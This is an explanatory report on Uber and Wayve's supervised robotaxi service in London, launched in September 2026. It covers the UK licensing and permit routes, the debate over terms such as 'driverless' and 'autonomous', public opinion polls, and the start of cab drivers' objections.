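# Reactions to Uber and Wayve's London robotaxi launch, and Europe's debate over self-driving vehicles

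## What Uber and Wayve launched in London, and under which rules

On 3 September 2026 Uber began offering Londoners rides in cars driven by software from Wayve, a British company founded in 2017. A licensed minicab driver sits behind the wheel of every car, watches the road and takes over if something goes wrong. Much of the press called the cars robotaxis, meaning self-driving cars that passengers hail for a fare, though some people disputed whether the word fits a car with a driver in it.

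Before the launch, no member of the public in Britain had been able to book a robotaxi ride, although other countries already had such services. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, was by then running cars with nobody behind the wheel in 14 American cities, and several Chinese companies were doing the same in China, according to the Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). Uber had also opened a service in Zagreb, Croatia, with safety drivers, who sit behind the wheel to supervise the software.

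The London fleet had about a dozen cars, in a city that has more than 120,000 taxi and minicab drivers, according to The Irish Times' *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London’s narrow streets* (2026). People were reacting at least as much to what might follow as to the launch itself. *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), a report by the committee of elected London Assembly members that scrutinises the Mayor on transport, covers their worries in chapters on road danger, congestion, accessibility, passenger safety, the emergency services and job losses.

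### A ride, step by step

Riders who request an UberX, Uber Electric or Uber Comfort in the Uber app may be offered a Wayve car if one is available, but they cannot request one specifically. They can improve their chances by opting in under the app's ride preferences. Uber (2026) reported that more than 140,000 Londoners had signed up by launch day.

The rider can accept the offer or switch to an ordinary car at any point before the Wayve car arrives. The app shows the fare in advance, and it is no higher than for a normal trip.

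What turns up is an electric Ford Mustang Mach-E. The rider unlocks the doors from the phone and starts the trip there or on a screen inside the car, which works in 64 languages and displays the route the software plans to take. At the end the app does not ask for a tip, although somebody has been sitting in the driver's seat the whole way. The cars go anywhere in London apart from the airports, according to Wayve (2026). (Business Travel News Europe described the exclusion more narrowly, as covering trips that start at an airport.)

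The driver does not steer but must be able to take the wheel at once. Accounts differ slightly on where drivers keep their hands. The Irish Times reported that on a drive past Westminster Abbey and the Houses of Parliament two days before the launch, the driver kept his hands in his lap through pedestrian crossings and roadworks while the wheel turned by itself. Popa (2026), in *Britain built a legal route to driverless taxis in May*, cites a ride by Bloomberg's Olivia Solon, who described hands hovering over the wheel.

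### How many cars

Three figures for the fleet went round in September, and they are easier to reconcile than they look.

Transport for London (TfL), the Mayor's transport body, licenses the capital's taxis and minicabs. It approved "up to 15 vehicles on a trial basis for a year", according to Caroline Russell, chair of the London Assembly's transport committee, in the Assembly's *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026). Sarfraz Maredia, Uber's head of autonomous mobility, told the Associated Press that the service would start with under 20. A week after the launch, Kersley (2026) reported in *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year* that 12 were on the road. Uber's "under 20" is a loose description of TfL's limit of 15, and 12 is most likely the number of licensed vehicles in service at the time.

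Every licence for a private hire vehicle (the legal name for a minicab) runs for one year, according to New Mobility News' *London clears Wayve and Uber for supervised robotaxi rides* (2026), so the one-year limit is not a special precaution for these cars. Their licences come up for renewal with TfL in August 2027.

There were 15 cars for the 140,000 people on the list, or about one for every 9,300. Uber said it would add vehicles as demand, readiness and regulation allowed. On 1 November, EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026) described a "still-limited rollout" with licensed drivers in the cars. No fleet count for November or December has surfaced, so the September figures are the latest.

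Uber owns and operates the cars, and Wayve supplies the software, according to The Next Web's *Uber and Wayve launch London’s first robotaxi service*. Uber also invested in Wayve when the two companies became partners in 2024, Sandle (2026) reported for Reuters in *Uber and AI-firm Wayve launch London's first robotaxis*, and it hopes to use Wayve-powered cars in other markets.

### How Wayve's software drives

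Many self-driving systems divide the work between several programs. One identifies the objects around the car. Another locates the car on a high-definition map, surveyed in advance down to the lane markings. Engineers write rules for what the car should do at a junction or behind a parked van, for example.

Wayve's system, which the company calls AV2.0, is "end-to-end", meaning that a single neural network takes in sensor data and outputs driving actions, without a detailed map or hand-written rules. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from training on many examples rather than from instructions somebody wrote. Roughly speaking, training adjusts the network's internal settings until its output resembles good driving. The London cars have radar and cameras on all sides, according to *Wayve and Uber receive private hire vehicle licences from Transport for London* (James, 2026).

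This approach is attractive because nobody has to survey a street before the car can use it. That is probably part of the reason the service could open across all of London at once, whereas a mapped system would tend to start with a few districts. Wayve also claims to have shown that its software adapts to more than 500 cities, but drives with a person at the wheel count towards that figure, and it doesn't measure how often that person had to step in.

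The drawback is that an inspector cannot look up a written rule for what the car will do when, for example, a cyclist wobbles, and has to judge the system by its tests and its record. The companies compare the software to a human driver learning from experience. Wayve's technology page describes a loop in which the company trains, evaluates and deploys its models. On that description, the learning happens in the company's development process, and the car does not improve during a trip.

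### The route they took: private hire licensing

British law had two routes for carrying paying passengers in a robotaxi. Uber and Wayve used the older one, minicab law.

Only black cabs may pick people up in the street. A private hire vehicle must be booked through a licensed operator, and the operator, driver and vehicle must all hold licences from the same authority. Transport for London (2025) summarised this central rule in evidence to Parliament, and people in the business call it the "triple lock".

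Uber already had a TfL operator's licence, and London has plenty of licensed drivers, so only the cars still needed licences. On 5 August the companies announced that TfL had licensed the cars after inspecting them against its ordinary policy and safety standards.

Legally, the Wayve car is a minicab. A licensed driver must sit in the driver's seat, stay ready to intervene and remain legally responsible for the car throughout the journey, even while software is driving, as Popa explains. The government's guidance for local authorities, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), states that vehicles in trials of this kind are "not 'self-driving'" in the legal sense, because the driver has the same responsibility as anyone else driving a car.

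The rides also come under a code of practice for trials from the Department for Transport (DfT), the ministry that sets the national rules. In a letter to the Assembly's committee, a DfT official, Connick (2026), in *Automated passenger services permitting in London*, set out what the code expects:

- a competent person with the right driving licence, "ready, able, and willing to take control"
- training for that person
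- a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the trial is safe
- data recording, and contact with the local authorities and emergency services

The code is not binding, although a court may consider a company's compliance after an accident. Testing without passengers needs no special permit if the company obeys traffic law, and Transport for London's *TfL approach to automated vehicles* says such trials do not always need TfL's permission. Wayve has tested in London since 2018, but the licensing rules only became relevant when it wanted to carry the public.

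### The route they did not take: the APS permit

The newer way is the Automated Passenger Services (APS) permit. Parliament created it in Part 5 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, and companies have been able to apply since 15 May 2026, when regulations (SI 2026/439) took effect. A company with a permit can run a service with nobody behind the wheel, and taxi, minicab and bus laws don't apply to that service within the area and vehicles the permit covers.

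The Transport Secretary grants the permit. In practice an agency, the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), does so on the minister's behalf. For now these are pilots, since the rest of the Act is due to come into force in the second half of 2027. The government's guidance and the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) describe a process that goes more or less like this:

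1. **Early talks.** The company discusses its plans with the DVSA, with the DfT's self-driving unit and with the Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA), which approves new vehicles. The guidance urges it to approach TfL at this point too, while no deadline is running.
2. **The car.** The VCA assesses whether the car can do all the driving with nobody watching over it, at least as safely as "a competent and careful human driver". It audits the company's processes, goes through the safety case and runs spot tests on roads, on tracks and in simulation. A car that passes receives an exemption from rules it cannot meet (the ban on leaving a vehicle unattended is the obvious one) and can then go on an official list of vehicles capable of driving themselves.
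3. **The service.** The DVSA examines the operation around the car: finances, emergency plans, the protection of passengers, provision for disabled people. It visits the site as well as reading the documents. This can run in parallel with the VCA's work.
4. **Local consent.** The DVSA asks TfL for a yes or a no, which TfL must give within six weeks, and consults the traffic authorities and emergency services.
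5. **The permit.** The DVSA decides, sets conditions and monitors the service from then on. The operator must report any collision within 24 hours.

Permits can last up to five years, but the first will run about 12 to 18 months, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport adopted Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations* (2026).

Under this route, a 2018 Act makes the insurer liable if a listed car causes an accident while driving itself. During the pilots, the permit holder and its partners handle software updates, maintenance and any problems on the road. Passengers are not responsible for how the car behaves.

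Uber and Wayve could not, in practice, apply for a permit while they still used a safety driver. The Act would allow it, since a permit may cover a trial that aims to develop self-driving vehicles, and the guidance for local authorities expects some services to use safety drivers. But the DVSA's *Apply for an Automated Passenger Service (APS) Permit* invites applications only for services without a safety driver, and the DfT's guidance for applicants also excludes any car that needs one. That left private hire licensing, which was also quick for Uber because it could easily get two of the three licences.

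Under the licence the companies hold, the service would be unlawful without a driver, however well the software drives. In that sense, Popa is right that the reason for the driver is "legal rather than technical". But permission to operate without a driver depends on a technical question, because the VCA has to find that the car needs no supervision. By 4 September, no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the permit process. The driver's presence therefore shows neither that Wayve's software needs help nor that bureaucracy alone is holding back a finished product.

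Maredia said the approval process "is still playing out", with no clear end date. Sandle listed delays at TfL among the remaining barriers.

### Dates

- **10 June 2025:** Wayve and Uber announce that they will run trials in London, a date recorded by the London Assembly (2026). On the same day the government announces that it will bring the permit scheme forward, ahead of the rest of the Act.
- **15 May 2026:** The permit regulations take effect.
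- **June 2026:** Uber opens its interest list, as reported in The Next Web's *Uber opens a London waitlist for Wayve robotaxis*.
- **5 August 2026:** The companies announce that the cars have their minicab licences. By now 100,000 people are on the list, and Uber promises some of them early rides before the full launch, according to Radio X's *Uber robotaxis set for London debut after getting minicab licences* (2026).
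- **3 September 2026:** The service opens to the public.

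## Is it a robotaxi with a driver inside? How the press described the launch

The launch coverage called the London cars "robotaxis", "driverless", "autonomous" and "self-driving", often as if the words meant the same thing. The cars are robotaxis if the word means only that people hail them for a fare and software does the driving. They are not driverless, nor are they autonomous or self-driving as British law defines those terms.

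The companies described the launch more carefully than some journalists did. In its launch post, Uber called the trips "supervised autonomous rides" and did not use the word "robotaxi". But it also said they were the first autonomous trips available to the public in the UK, and whether that is true depends on what "autonomous" means.

### What each word requires

"Driverless" is the simplest: nobody sits behind the wheel.

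"Autonomous" has a definition in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. A vehicle travels autonomously if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention" in the driving. Wayve's software controls the London cars, but the driver is there to watch and step in. So the cars don't travel autonomously in the Act's sense, however rarely the driver touches the wheel. (The definition leaves open where the monitor sits. Somebody watching over a video link, ready to brake, would presumably count as well.)

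Whether a car counts as self-driving depends on whether the person inside must pay attention, because that affects whether they can be blamed. Philip Lewis (2026), in *Driverless cars in London*, a briefing for the London Assembly, quotes the Law Commissions, the official law-reform bodies that recommended the new legal framework: "Humans either pay attention or they do not." A person can fairly be held responsible for missing a hazard if they had to keep watching the road, but not if they were allowed to stop. The government uses "self-driving" in much the same way.

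The industry uses "autonomous" more loosely. In April Waymo (2026) announced that it was starting "autonomous driving with trained specialists behind the wheel" in London, and it kept "fully autonomous" for the ride-hailing service it hopes to offer later. Uber and Wayve also call a car autonomous when software drives while a person monitors it, and they add the word "supervised".

Engineers also have a scale, from level zero (no automation) to level five (a car that needs no human anywhere), though the DfT has stopped using it. When Wayve and Uber announced their plans in June 2025, they promised trials of "Level 4 (L4) fully autonomous vehicles". Philip Lewis describes level four as technology that is in control with very little need for human intervention. By that description, the London cars are level four only if their drivers rarely have to take over, and Uber's launch post gives no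 figure for how often they do.

### Four cases

The table applies these tests to four kinds of car, with the British definition of "autonomous" as the yardstick even for services abroad.

| Case | Who watches the road | Robotaxi? | Autonomous under the Act? | Driverless? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber and Wayve in London | A licensed minicab driver | Yes, supervised | No | No |
| Uber and Pony.ai in Zagreb | A safety driver | Yes, supervised | No | No |
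| Waymo in US cities | Nobody in the car | Yes | Yes, if nobody monitors it remotely, ready to intervene | Yes |
| Ordinary car with driver assistance | Its driver | No | No | No |

Slaughter and May, a law firm, concluded that "hands off, eyes on" steering in ordinary cars should not pass the self-driving test, because drivers can take their hands off the wheel but must still pay attention. The London cars fail the test for the same reason, so it is unclear why they should be called robotaxis.

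Wayve's software does far more of the driving than the driver assistance in an ordinary minicab. A minicab driver who uses lane-centring on a motorway still decides when to pull out at a junction and what to do about a parked van. Wayve's software attempts the whole trip, and its developers intend to remove the driver eventually. This is a difference of degree, though, and ordinary cars are catching up. Philip Lewis cites an industry estimate that about 5% of cars in the UK had level-two assistance at the end of 2022, and a forecast of 44% by 2030.

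### Who may call a car "autonomous"

The government considers this vocabulary important enough to regulate. *Automated vehicles* (2025), a consultation paper from its self-driving unit, CCAV, collects evidence that the public is confused. In a 2022 survey of 2,000 British car owners, 52% believed they could already buy a car that drives itself, as did 77% of those aged 17 to 25. When the DfT surveyed 4,027 people in 2023, half were unsure whether a vehicle could legally drive itself, and the rest split almost evenly between yes and no. The research also indicated that people get their ideas from the media, advertising and branding, so careless headlines may add to the confusion.

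From 7 January 2027, companies marketing vehicles to their users may apply eight terms, including "autonomous", "driverless" and "self-driving", only to vehicles that the authorities have approved as able to drive themselves, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). The list does not include "robotaxi" or "AI driver", a term close to the name of Wayve's product, the Wayve AI Driver. Connected Automated Driving's *New regulation to protect terms used to describe self-driving vehicles* (2026) explains that those two terms come under a broader offence of confusing people about what a vehicle can do.

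Uber and Wayve probably won't have to stop writing "autonomous" in January. Both offences concern promotion aimed at a vehicle's "end-users", roughly the people who own or drive it. In a CCAV example that closely resembles the London service, a developer issues a press release about self-driving trials with paying customers, in unapproved cars with a safety driver. This is not an offence, because neither the passengers nor the safety drivers are end-users. A carmaker that sold Wayve's software to private motorists would have to be more careful. Ordinary news reports are not promotion, so newspapers can keep describing the cars as they like.

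### Which outlets told readers about the driver

Two outlets mentioned the human in the car in their headlines. The technology site Engadget ran *Uber launches first robotaxis in London (with human supervisors)* (Bonk, 2026), and the American broadcaster CBS News ran *Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel* (2026).

The listings magazine Time Out went furthest the other way. Feilden (2026), in *You can now order a self-driving taxi in London*, told readers that "your next Uber could be driving itself" and that "we're officially living in the future". The headline and opening lines don't mention a driver. The word "order" is also wrong, because riders cannot request a Wayve car.

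The news agencies' descriptions fell in between. BNN Bloomberg in Canada ran the Associated Press (AP) story as *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News in Turkey drew on Agence France-Presse (AFP) material for *Uber, Wayve launch London’s first robotaxi service*.

| Outlet | Word used in the headline | Where the driver first appears | Main angle |
|---|---|---|---|
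| AP, in BNN Bloomberg and Newsday | Robotaxi | Fourth paragraph | Europe's caution beside the US and China |
| Reuters (Sandle) | Robotaxis | Straight after the opening sentence | What the companies and the minister said |
| AFP material, in Hürriyet Daily News | Robotaxi | First sentence | A small start, and the race with rivals |
| The New York Times, in The Irish Times | Driverless robotaxis | Third paragraph | Difficult streets and a big market |
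| Bloomberg, as Popa relays it | "Autonomous", in a newsletter | In the same phrase | A reporter's ride |
| Engadget (Bonk) | Robotaxis | Headline | The launch, with its main qualification |
| Time Out (Feilden) | Self-driving taxi | Not in the headline or opening lines | A novelty for Londoners |
| The Next Web (Popa) | Robotaxi, driverless | Line below the headline | The driverless permit that nobody used |
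| The Londoner (Kersley) | Driverless taxis, which "aren't coming" | Third paragraph | Why the real thing is late |
| CBS News | Robotaxis | Headline | Uber's hardest city so far |

The AP, Reuters and New York Times all disclosed the driver within the first four paragraphs of their stories, and the AP's photograph showed him with his hands at the ready. The problem was mostly in the headlines, which are all that many people see.

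The Irish Times made the clearest error. It used "driverless" in its headline for a New York Times article that applies the word to cars in San Francisco, Beijing and Abu Dhabi but calls the London ones "autonomous". The article also wrongly implies that the London robotaxi has no driver when it says that "Uber will send a car with a driver" if customers decline the robotaxi.

### The sceptics' case

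Some journalists thought the launch amounted to very little. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A licensed person must sit at the wheel of every car and answer for how it drives, so in law the car is not driving itself.
2. Only about a dozen of these cars are working.
3. No company in London has a permit to run cars without that person.
4. Therefore nothing driverless has arrived.

Popa set out the legal steps the day after the launch. Kersley made the case more colourfully in The Londoner on 10 September, beginning with Uber and Wayve's launch-night party in Lindley Hall, an ornate building near Westminster. Models in white Formula 1 jumpsuits stood motionless and silent by the door. Guests had free drinks and display cars to look at, but DJ Fat Tony played so loudly that they could hardly talk. Early invitations had promised a celebration of "autonomous rides in the city for the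 first time", but Kersley wrote that the party marked the arrival of Wayve's cars on the Uber app "with a driver sitting in the front seat". He compared the 12 cars with the city's population of over nine million and the app's 45,000 other licensed drivers.

The conclusion is correct, and it follows from the first step alone. The size of the fleet is irrelevant to it, because twelve cars with nobody in them would still have been driverless. The argument doesn't show that nothing new happened. Kersley himself calls the cars "autonomous", and hailing one was new to Britain.

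His complaint about lateness is harder to answer. He writes that the government had pledged that services like Wayve's and Waymo's would reach London by the spring of 2026. But the driver had been part of the plan since at least June 2025, when an AFP report in Fortune (2025) explained that the services would start with a human in the driver's seat. People who had seen only the words "fully autonomous" in the companies' announcement that week could reasonably have expected driverless cars from the start.

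### The reply: a stage on the way

Uber and Wayve present supervision as the first phase. "It's going to be a phased deployment, so we're going to start off small," Wendy Lee, Uber's head of product, told AFP. Alex Kendall, Wayve's chief executive, called the launch "one milestone in a continuing long journey" in an interview with The New York Times. Sandle reported that Maredia expects it to "build credibility with consumers as well as with the government".

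Siddartha Khastgir, who leads research on safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, supported the supervised launch. In the university's *WMG Professor welcomes Wayve-Uber announcement on autonomous rides* (2026), he argued that nobody should "simply arrive in London and deploy autonomous technology". He said a supervised service lets operators learn the city's peculiarities and policymakers learn what passengers want, while someone is there to keep the ride safe. He added that his group has experimental evidence that first-hand experience is the most effective way to build trust in the technology.

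Waymo's testing in London supports the idea that this is a normal stage. The company already runs driverless cars in American cities, but in London it started on closed courses, then had people drive the cars for tens of thousands of miles, and only then let the software drive with specialists at the wheel.

Wayve has tested in London for years, so a dozen more supervised cars probably add only modestly to what its engineers know about the driving. The Uber service adds passengers, which lets the companies find out whether people accept the car when the app offers it, whether they can find it at the kerb and whether they ride again. This will not show whether the car is safe without a supervisor.

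Neither company has set a date for removing the drivers, according to Hürriyet Daily News, and analysts cited in the New York Times article thought a wider rollout might not come until 2027 or 2028. Outsiders also can't judge how far along this stage is until the companies publish how the cars are doing against the safety standard for a driverless permit.

### Which "firsts" hold

In their joint press release, Uber and Wayve called the service the UK's first in autonomous ride-hailing. That claim and the many headlines about London's first robotaxis are accurate if supervised rides count as autonomous.

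The release's headline wrongly announced the "First-Ever Autonomous Rides in the UK". Uber's rides were supervised, so they qualify as autonomous only if supervised rides count, and in that case there were earlier ones. Members of the public took part in self-driving trials as part of the DfT's research in 2023, and that year Wayve's cars delivered groceries for the supermarket chain Asda in west London with a safety driver and an Asda employee on board. Michelle Lewis (2026) repeated the claim in *Uber just launched the UK's first autonomous rides in London*, written for the electric-vehicle site Electrek.

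Uber's version, which adds "available to the public", is better but still too broad. From 2023 to early 2025, the bus company Stagecoach ran CAVForth, a service between Fife and Edinburgh in which software drove the buses under a safety driver's supervision and anyone could board for the normal fare.

London was Uber's second European robotaxi city. In June 2026, a news report reposted by the University of Georgia, *Uber and Wayve set to launch first UK robotaxis in summer*, predicted that London would be the first in Europe, but Uber opened in Zagreb in August. London was the first place where the public could ride with Wayve's software on Uber.

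The most inflated claim was an Asian Voice headline, *London set for world's first commercial driverless taxi* (2026). The article itself was fairly accurate. It claimed only that London would be the first city in the world to use Wayve's technology for commercial passenger journeys, and it mentioned the safety driver.

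## Riders and the public: curiosity, test rides and opinion polls

By launch day more than 140,000 Londoners had asked Uber for the chance of a ride with Wayve's software. Yet when YouGov polled the city in June, 42% opposed robotaxis and only 29% supported them, according to the GLA's *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026). (The GLA, or Greater London Authority, consists of the Mayor and the London Assembly.)

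These figures are compatible because "acceptance" covers several things. People can join a list out of curiosity and never ride, enjoy a ride but object to robotaxis, or welcome robotaxis but distrust the companies that run them.

### Signing up

Uber opened its interest list on 8 June, according to Shortlist's *Uber's autonomous driverless taxis are coming to London*. Joining is free and, according to Uber's instructions, takes a few taps in the app's settings. UKTN reported in August that more than 100,000 people had joined within eight weeks. That is an average of roughly 1,700 sign-ups a day up to the licensing announcement on 5 August. The average was about 1,400 a day from then until the launch, so interest held up fairly well over the summer.

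Annie Duvnjak, who runs Uber's autonomous operations worldwide, described "an incredible response from Londoners who are excited" to try the technology, Radio X reported. The sign-up list was long for a service with 15 cars, but only about one in 65 of London's more than nine million people had joined it.

That share probably understates public curiosity. Only Uber customers can join the list, and many people willing to try a robotaxi never look at the settings menu. In the June poll, 7% of adults said they were "very likely" to use one, several times the share on the list.

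Signing up also does not commit people to riding in a Wayve car, since they can still decline one when the app offers it. Opponents have no equivalent list to join, so the length of Uber's list cannot measure the balance of opinion. The share of riders who accept the car when offered one, and the share who ride again, would be much better evidence of demand.

### Taking a ride

Most published accounts come from journalists and politicians on demonstration rides, for which the company can pick the route, the hour and the driver.

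In February, Fortune (2026) carried an Associated Press journalist's account of taking one of the earlier rides, a three-mile loop of north London. The car braked firmly once, but the ride was otherwise smooth.

About ten years before his ride with Wayve, the BBC's London transport correspondent was in a self-driving car on the A3, a main road out of London, when it failed to recognise a road sweeper and accelerated into it. The safety driver had to intervene. Another test car, near the O2 arena, kept breaking down. In the BBC's *London's driverless revolution*, he called the Wayve ride "a moment of incomprehension", made stranger by the nonchalance of the two men from the company in the car with him.

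In June, members of the London Assembly's transport committee spent 15 minutes in a Wayve car in Islington, according to PHTM's *London politicians trial driverless taxis in Islington* (2026), a report for the taxi and minicab trade. Caroline Russell, the committee's chair, found the ride smooth and "really quite dull". She praised the car for obeying speed limits, keeping its distance from cyclists and watching out for pedestrians.

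She still warned that commercial robotaxis could lead to job losses and more traffic. A good ride in one car could not settle her worry about what large numbers of them would do to London, so test rides may not win over critics who share that concern.

Two days before the launch, Wayve's cars took reporters around Westminster. The Irish Times described a New York Times ride, with Wayve's Alex Kendall in the back seat, during which the driver's hands stayed in his lap. Hürriyet Daily News reported that the operator briefly took control at an intersection during an Agence France-Presse demonstration near Big Ben the same day. The two articles give different impressions of how much help the software needs, and neither ride was long enough to show how often drivers intervene.

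Two reporters tried the cars in launch week. Bloomberg's Olivia Solon rode in one on a wet morning, according to Popa, and CBS News filmed its reporter's trip. These rides may have been closer to what customers get, though it is unclear whether either reporter hailed the car as a customer would.

No first-hand account by an ordinary paying passenger has surfaced from between the launch and early December, though some riders have probably posted about their trips on social media. The available accounts of the rides still come from people who were there for work, and they include little about what regular customers would care about, such as how long they waited or whether the car stopped somewhere sensible.

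### One car for every 3,000 drivers

The size of the fleet helps to explain the silence. The Uber app has about 45,000 other licensed drivers in London, against TfL's limit of 15 Wayve cars:

15 ÷ 45,000 = 1 in 3,000

If Uber assigned trips at random and each Wayve car did as many trips as the average driver, a customer would get a Wayve car about once in 3,000 trips. Someone who took two Ubers a week would have roughly a 3% chance of getting one in a year.

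The real odds are better for people who have opted in, and a car can work longer hours than a driver if several drivers share it. But if each of the 15 cars had carried 20 different people every day from the launch to 5 December, which is probably generous, about 28,000 people, or 0.3% of the city, would have had a ride. Even if all of them came from the interest list, four out of five people on it would still be waiting.

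On either calculation, hardly any Londoners could have judged the service from experience. This may remain true for a long time. Waymo opened its Los Angeles service to everyone in November 2024, but the University of Southern California found in a 2026 survey that only 5% of Los Angeles County residents had used a robotaxi in the previous year, while 28% had used services such as Uber or Lyft. Kadence, a market research company, cited the survey in an article on London's robotaxis.

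### Approving of robotaxis

YouGov questioned 1,053 adult Londoners online between 12 and 19 June 2026 and weighted the answers to represent the city's adults. It asked whether they supported robotaxis in principle, would use one and would trust the companies with their personal data.

| Answer | Robotaxis in London | Using one | Trusting companies with data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most favourable | Strongly support: 7% | Very likely: 7% | A great deal: 2% |
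| Favourable | Tend to support: 22% | Fairly likely: 22% | A fair amount: 15% |
| Neutral | Neither: 23% | Not an option | Not an option |
| Unfavourable | Tend to oppose: 19% | Fairly unlikely: 22% | Not very much: 34% |
| Most unfavourable | Strongly oppose: 23% | Very unlikely: 39% | Not at all: 39% |
| Don't know | 6% | 11% | 10% |

A poll of this size has a margin of error of about three percentage points. The usual formula, for a share *p* in a sample of *n* people, is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the 42% who were opposed:

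1.96 × √(0.42 × 0.58 ÷ 1,053) ≈ 0.030, or 3 points

So opposition among all London adults was probably between 39% and 45%. The same sum for support gives 26% to 32%. The 13-point gap between them has a wider margin, of about five points, but even a gap of eight points would leave opponents clearly ahead. (The formula assumes a random sample. YouGov surveys people who have agreed to take part in its polls, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.)

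In the London Assembly's *42% of Londoners oppose introduction of robocabs* (2026), Russell called the strength of opposition "concerning" and said that the Department for Transport and TfL should "sit up" and take the results seriously. The 42% who were opposed outnumbered supporters but were not a majority, and 29% of Londoners took neither side or didn't know.

Some 61% of Londoners said they were unlikely to use a robotaxi, while 42% opposed having them in the city. At least 19% would therefore probably avoid riding in robotaxis without objecting to them.

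YouGov's question described the cars as "driverless taxis or robotaxis", so people were not judging the supervised rides that Uber began selling 11 weeks later, in September. When asked for up to three main concerns, 28% of respondents picked the absence of a human driver, which did not apply to those rides because every car had one.

The most common concerns were:

- how the car would respond to unexpected situations, such as emergencies (48%)
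- road danger and collisions (41%)
- system failure or technical problems (39%)

Job losses came well behind, at 25%, and congestion near the bottom, at 6%. These were the two objections Russell had raised after her ride. The public may still care about both. Respondents could choose only three answers, and congestion is hard to picture before there are many cars.

Men, people aged 35 to 49, Asian Londoners, private renters and people living in inner London were more likely than others to support robotaxis and to say they would use one. The age pattern is a little surprising because trust was highest among the young in a 2026 American survey by TaskUs, which Kadence also cites. In that survey, 29% of Generation Z fully trusted a robotaxi to handle an unexpected situation, compared with 11% of baby boomers.

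### Trusting the cars and the companies

Only 17% of Londoners in the June poll trusted robotaxi companies a great deal or a fair amount to collect and analyse their personal data. The question was only about data, and someone who expects a company to misuse location records might still expect its cars to drive safely. Privacy does not seem to be what mainly puts people off, since just 7% named it as a main concern.

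In a separate poll, YouGov asked 1,000 adults across Britain how much they would trust a driverless taxi. Of these, 3% answered "a great deal" and 14% "a fair amount", while 79% had little or no trust. A majority of respondents, 59%, would not feel comfortable riding in one under any circumstances.

In the same poll, 85% said they would choose a taxi with a human driver if the price and convenience were the same. Uber's London riders have nearly that choice, because a Wayve car costs no more than an ordinary one and they can switch to an ordinary one. Many of the 85% may not mind a Wayve car while a licensed driver sits in the front seat. Once the driver is gone, the companies would probably have to offer cheaper rides or shorter waits to attract them.

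People may be more willing to ride than these answers suggest. The Harris Poll's *UK consumers don’t fully trust driverless taxis but would still use them* reports that people across the UK were more likely to say they would use a driverless taxi than to say they felt comfortable with one. In cities, 18% were "very likely" to use one, more than double the figure in the GLA's London poll. Yet 49% of the same respondents thought driverless taxis would be less safe than human-driven ones, and 44% worried about hacking, compared with 13% in the London poll.

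Some of these differences must come from how the pollsters asked. For instance, the Londoners could name only three concerns, which would push hacking down the list. The percentages depend heavily on the wording, so the general wariness is a more reliable finding than any single figure.

Opinium's *Public attitudes to driverless cars* (2026), a UK poll for the launch of the Institute for Driverless Transport, had similar results. In April a slim majority of respondents could name at least one potential benefit, but the most common answer was that driverless cars had none. Many had no opinion on some of the wider questions.

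### Will people get used to them?

Londonist's August guide, *Robotaxis*, suggested that some of the 42% opposition was "probably a fear of the unknown" and would fade. The companies are also counting on attitudes to change. Uber's Sarfraz Maredia told The New York Times that public acceptance would depend on "proving that it's safe and proving that it's reliable".

There is some support for this. In a driving simulator experiment, *Calibrating trust through knowledge*, Khastgir and colleagues (2018) found that people trusted an automated system more once they knew what it could and could not do. The experiment did not test whether first-hand experience builds trust. Most Londoners would also be comfortable on self-driving trains and Tubes, especially with a member of staff on board, according to YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology*. They have had decades to get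 used to the Docklands Light Railway, whose trains normally run without a driver but with a member of staff. But trains don't have to cope with cyclists, so people may simply be judging, reasonably, that driving a train is easier.

Between 2020 and 2024, before the launch, the share of Londoners who would feel "very safe" as a passenger in a driverless car in a big city rose from 2% to 10%. Highways News reported the rise under the headline *Survey suggests fivefold increase in Londoners feeling “very safe” in driverless cars*. But the share who would feel "very unsafe" did not fall. It went from 23% to 26%, a change small enough to be chance, so the trend was less encouraging for the companies than it first looked.

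Polls published since the launch don't show people becoming more comfortable with self-driving cars either. Jervis (2026) reports in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*, an Auto Express article of 12 November, that British people are the most uncomfortable in the world about riding in a driverless car and that they fear job losses most. In June, only a quarter of Londoners had listed jobs among their main concerns. The launch may have made people think more about drivers' livelihoods, but comparing the polls can't establish that, because the later one was national and asked different questions.

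Most Londoners, too, feel uncomfortable about self-driving cars, according to YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?*, which was online by mid-November. Yet they tend to believe the cars will one day be as safe as human-driven ones. So many are probably uncomfortable about riding in them now, and may change their minds if the safety record is good.

Testing whether a ride changes minds is difficult because people who choose a Wayve car are already keener than average, so comparing them with everybody else would overstate the rides' effect. Uber could make a fairer comparison by surveying people on the interest list before and after the first months, then comparing those who happened to get a Wayve car with those who didn't. Frequent customers would still be more likely to get a ride, but everyone in the comparison would have started out curious.

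## Can the cars cope with London's streets? Cab drivers' doubts and the safety evidence

In YouGov's June poll, Londoners' most common worry about robotaxis was how the cars would handle unexpected situations. Black cab drivers who have spoken to the press expect the cars to handle them badly. The drivers are right that London is hard to drive in, and self-driving cars do seem to have got stuck there. But nobody has published how often that happens, and the best evidence on crashes comes from another company's cars in American cities.

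### The cab drivers' argument

Steve McNamara is general secretary of the Licensed Taxi Drivers' Association, which represents black cab drivers. He made the case against robotaxis in several interviews before the launch, and individual drivers have added to it. Put together, it goes roughly like this:

1. London's streets are unusually irregular and crowded.
2. Driving on them takes constant negotiation with other drivers and with pedestrians, who may cross anywhere.
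3. Software can't negotiate like that.
4. Therefore robotaxis will fail in London or block the traffic.

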